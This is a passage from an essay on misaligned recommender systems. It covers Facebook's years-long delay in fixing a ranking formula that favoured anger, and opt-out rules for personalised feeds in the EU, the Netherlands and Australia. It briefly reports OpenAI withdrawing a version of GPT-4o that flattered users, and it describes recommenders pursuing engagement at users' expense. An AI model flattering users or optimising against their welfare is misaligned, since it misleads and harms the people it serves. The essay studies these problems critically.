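The leaked documents give a partial picture, and the company denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. Even so, the episode is hard to reconcile with the hope that designers will promptly fix whatever harms users. Facebook took years to act, even though its researchers had found the problem and, in the case of the angry emoji, a remedy that turned out to involve no trade-off. The theorem on frequently updating an objective requires the system to move slowly between reviews, but a platform that retrains its models constantly and reviews its ranking weights every year or two does the opposite.

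Correction can be much faster when the harm is obvious. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, after users posted many absurd examples on social media. But no single post could have revealed that Facebook's formula favoured anger. Harm from a more capable recommender may be even harder to see, because as its individual recommendations look better, more of the remaining harm lies in patterns that only the company can measure.

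As a recommender becomes more capable and accounts for more of a platform's engagement, the company also has more to lose by giving up the objective behind it. The angry emoji shows that a company can make some corrections without losing anything, but a company that finds such corrections will naturally make them first.

### The right to refuse personalised ranking

Governments have begun to give users a way to avoid a recommender without leaving the platform. Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules* reported that regulators complained about how hard it was to opt out. Some platforms also reset the choice. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed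 without profiling once they had chosen it, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom.

Australia has tried to avoid these problems. In September 2026 the prime minister and communications minister announced a draft law in *My feed, My Way* (Albanese and Wells), which said that platforms would have to notify every new and existing user that they can choose their default feed. People over 16 could choose personalised recommendations or a feed of the accounts they follow. Parliament passed the law on 25 November, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), and the opposition has promised to repeal it if it wins the 2028 election. The Standard's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech* reports that the law takes effect in twelve months. A company that breaks it can be fined 5% of its global turnover or A$109 million,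 whichever is greater.

An opt-out makes the recommender less capable for people who opt out, because the platform can no longer apply what it knows about them to their default feed. It doesn't change the recommender's objective for everyone else. It mainly makes the recommender easier to leave, which could also help people who never opt out. In the two-selves model, people with better alternatives quit sooner, and a decent chronological feed would be one. A platform that wants to keep its users on the personalised feed then has to make that feed less moreish or more worthwhile.

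That works only if users can realistically leave. Rashina Hoda, a software engineering professor quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, worries that inertia will keep most people where they are. The notification should help. Roughly one in four participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment already used X's chronological feed, which suggests that a visible alternative attracts some users. According to Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026), Meta and other companies say that people claim to prefer feeds without an algorithm but always engage less with them. People would engage less with a chronological feed if it were worse, but also if it were easier to stop using.

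The choice may also be too crude. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026) pointed out that an all-or-nothing option does little for someone who wants a few recommendations among posts from friends. It also does nothing about accounts that people followed because of the algorithm, or about authors who write for the personalised feed.

In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, one academic argues that making the safer setting the default and limiting what recommenders may pursue would both matter much more than an opt-out. Only the second measure would change the objective, so it would be the most direct remedy for a misaligned recommender. But a regulator would have to specify a better objective, and Facebook's experience with meaningful social interactions suggests that a sensible-sounding one can easily go wrong.

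The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) allowed the minister to require tools that give users control over the kind of content a service recommends, rather than only an on-off switch. It also required companies to assess the risk of harm every year, and before any change to a service that could introduce new or additional risks. If regulators applied that requirement to ranking models, a platform would have to consider, before releasing a more capable recommender, whether it might harm users. None of the draft's main duties set a rule for what a recommender should maximise.
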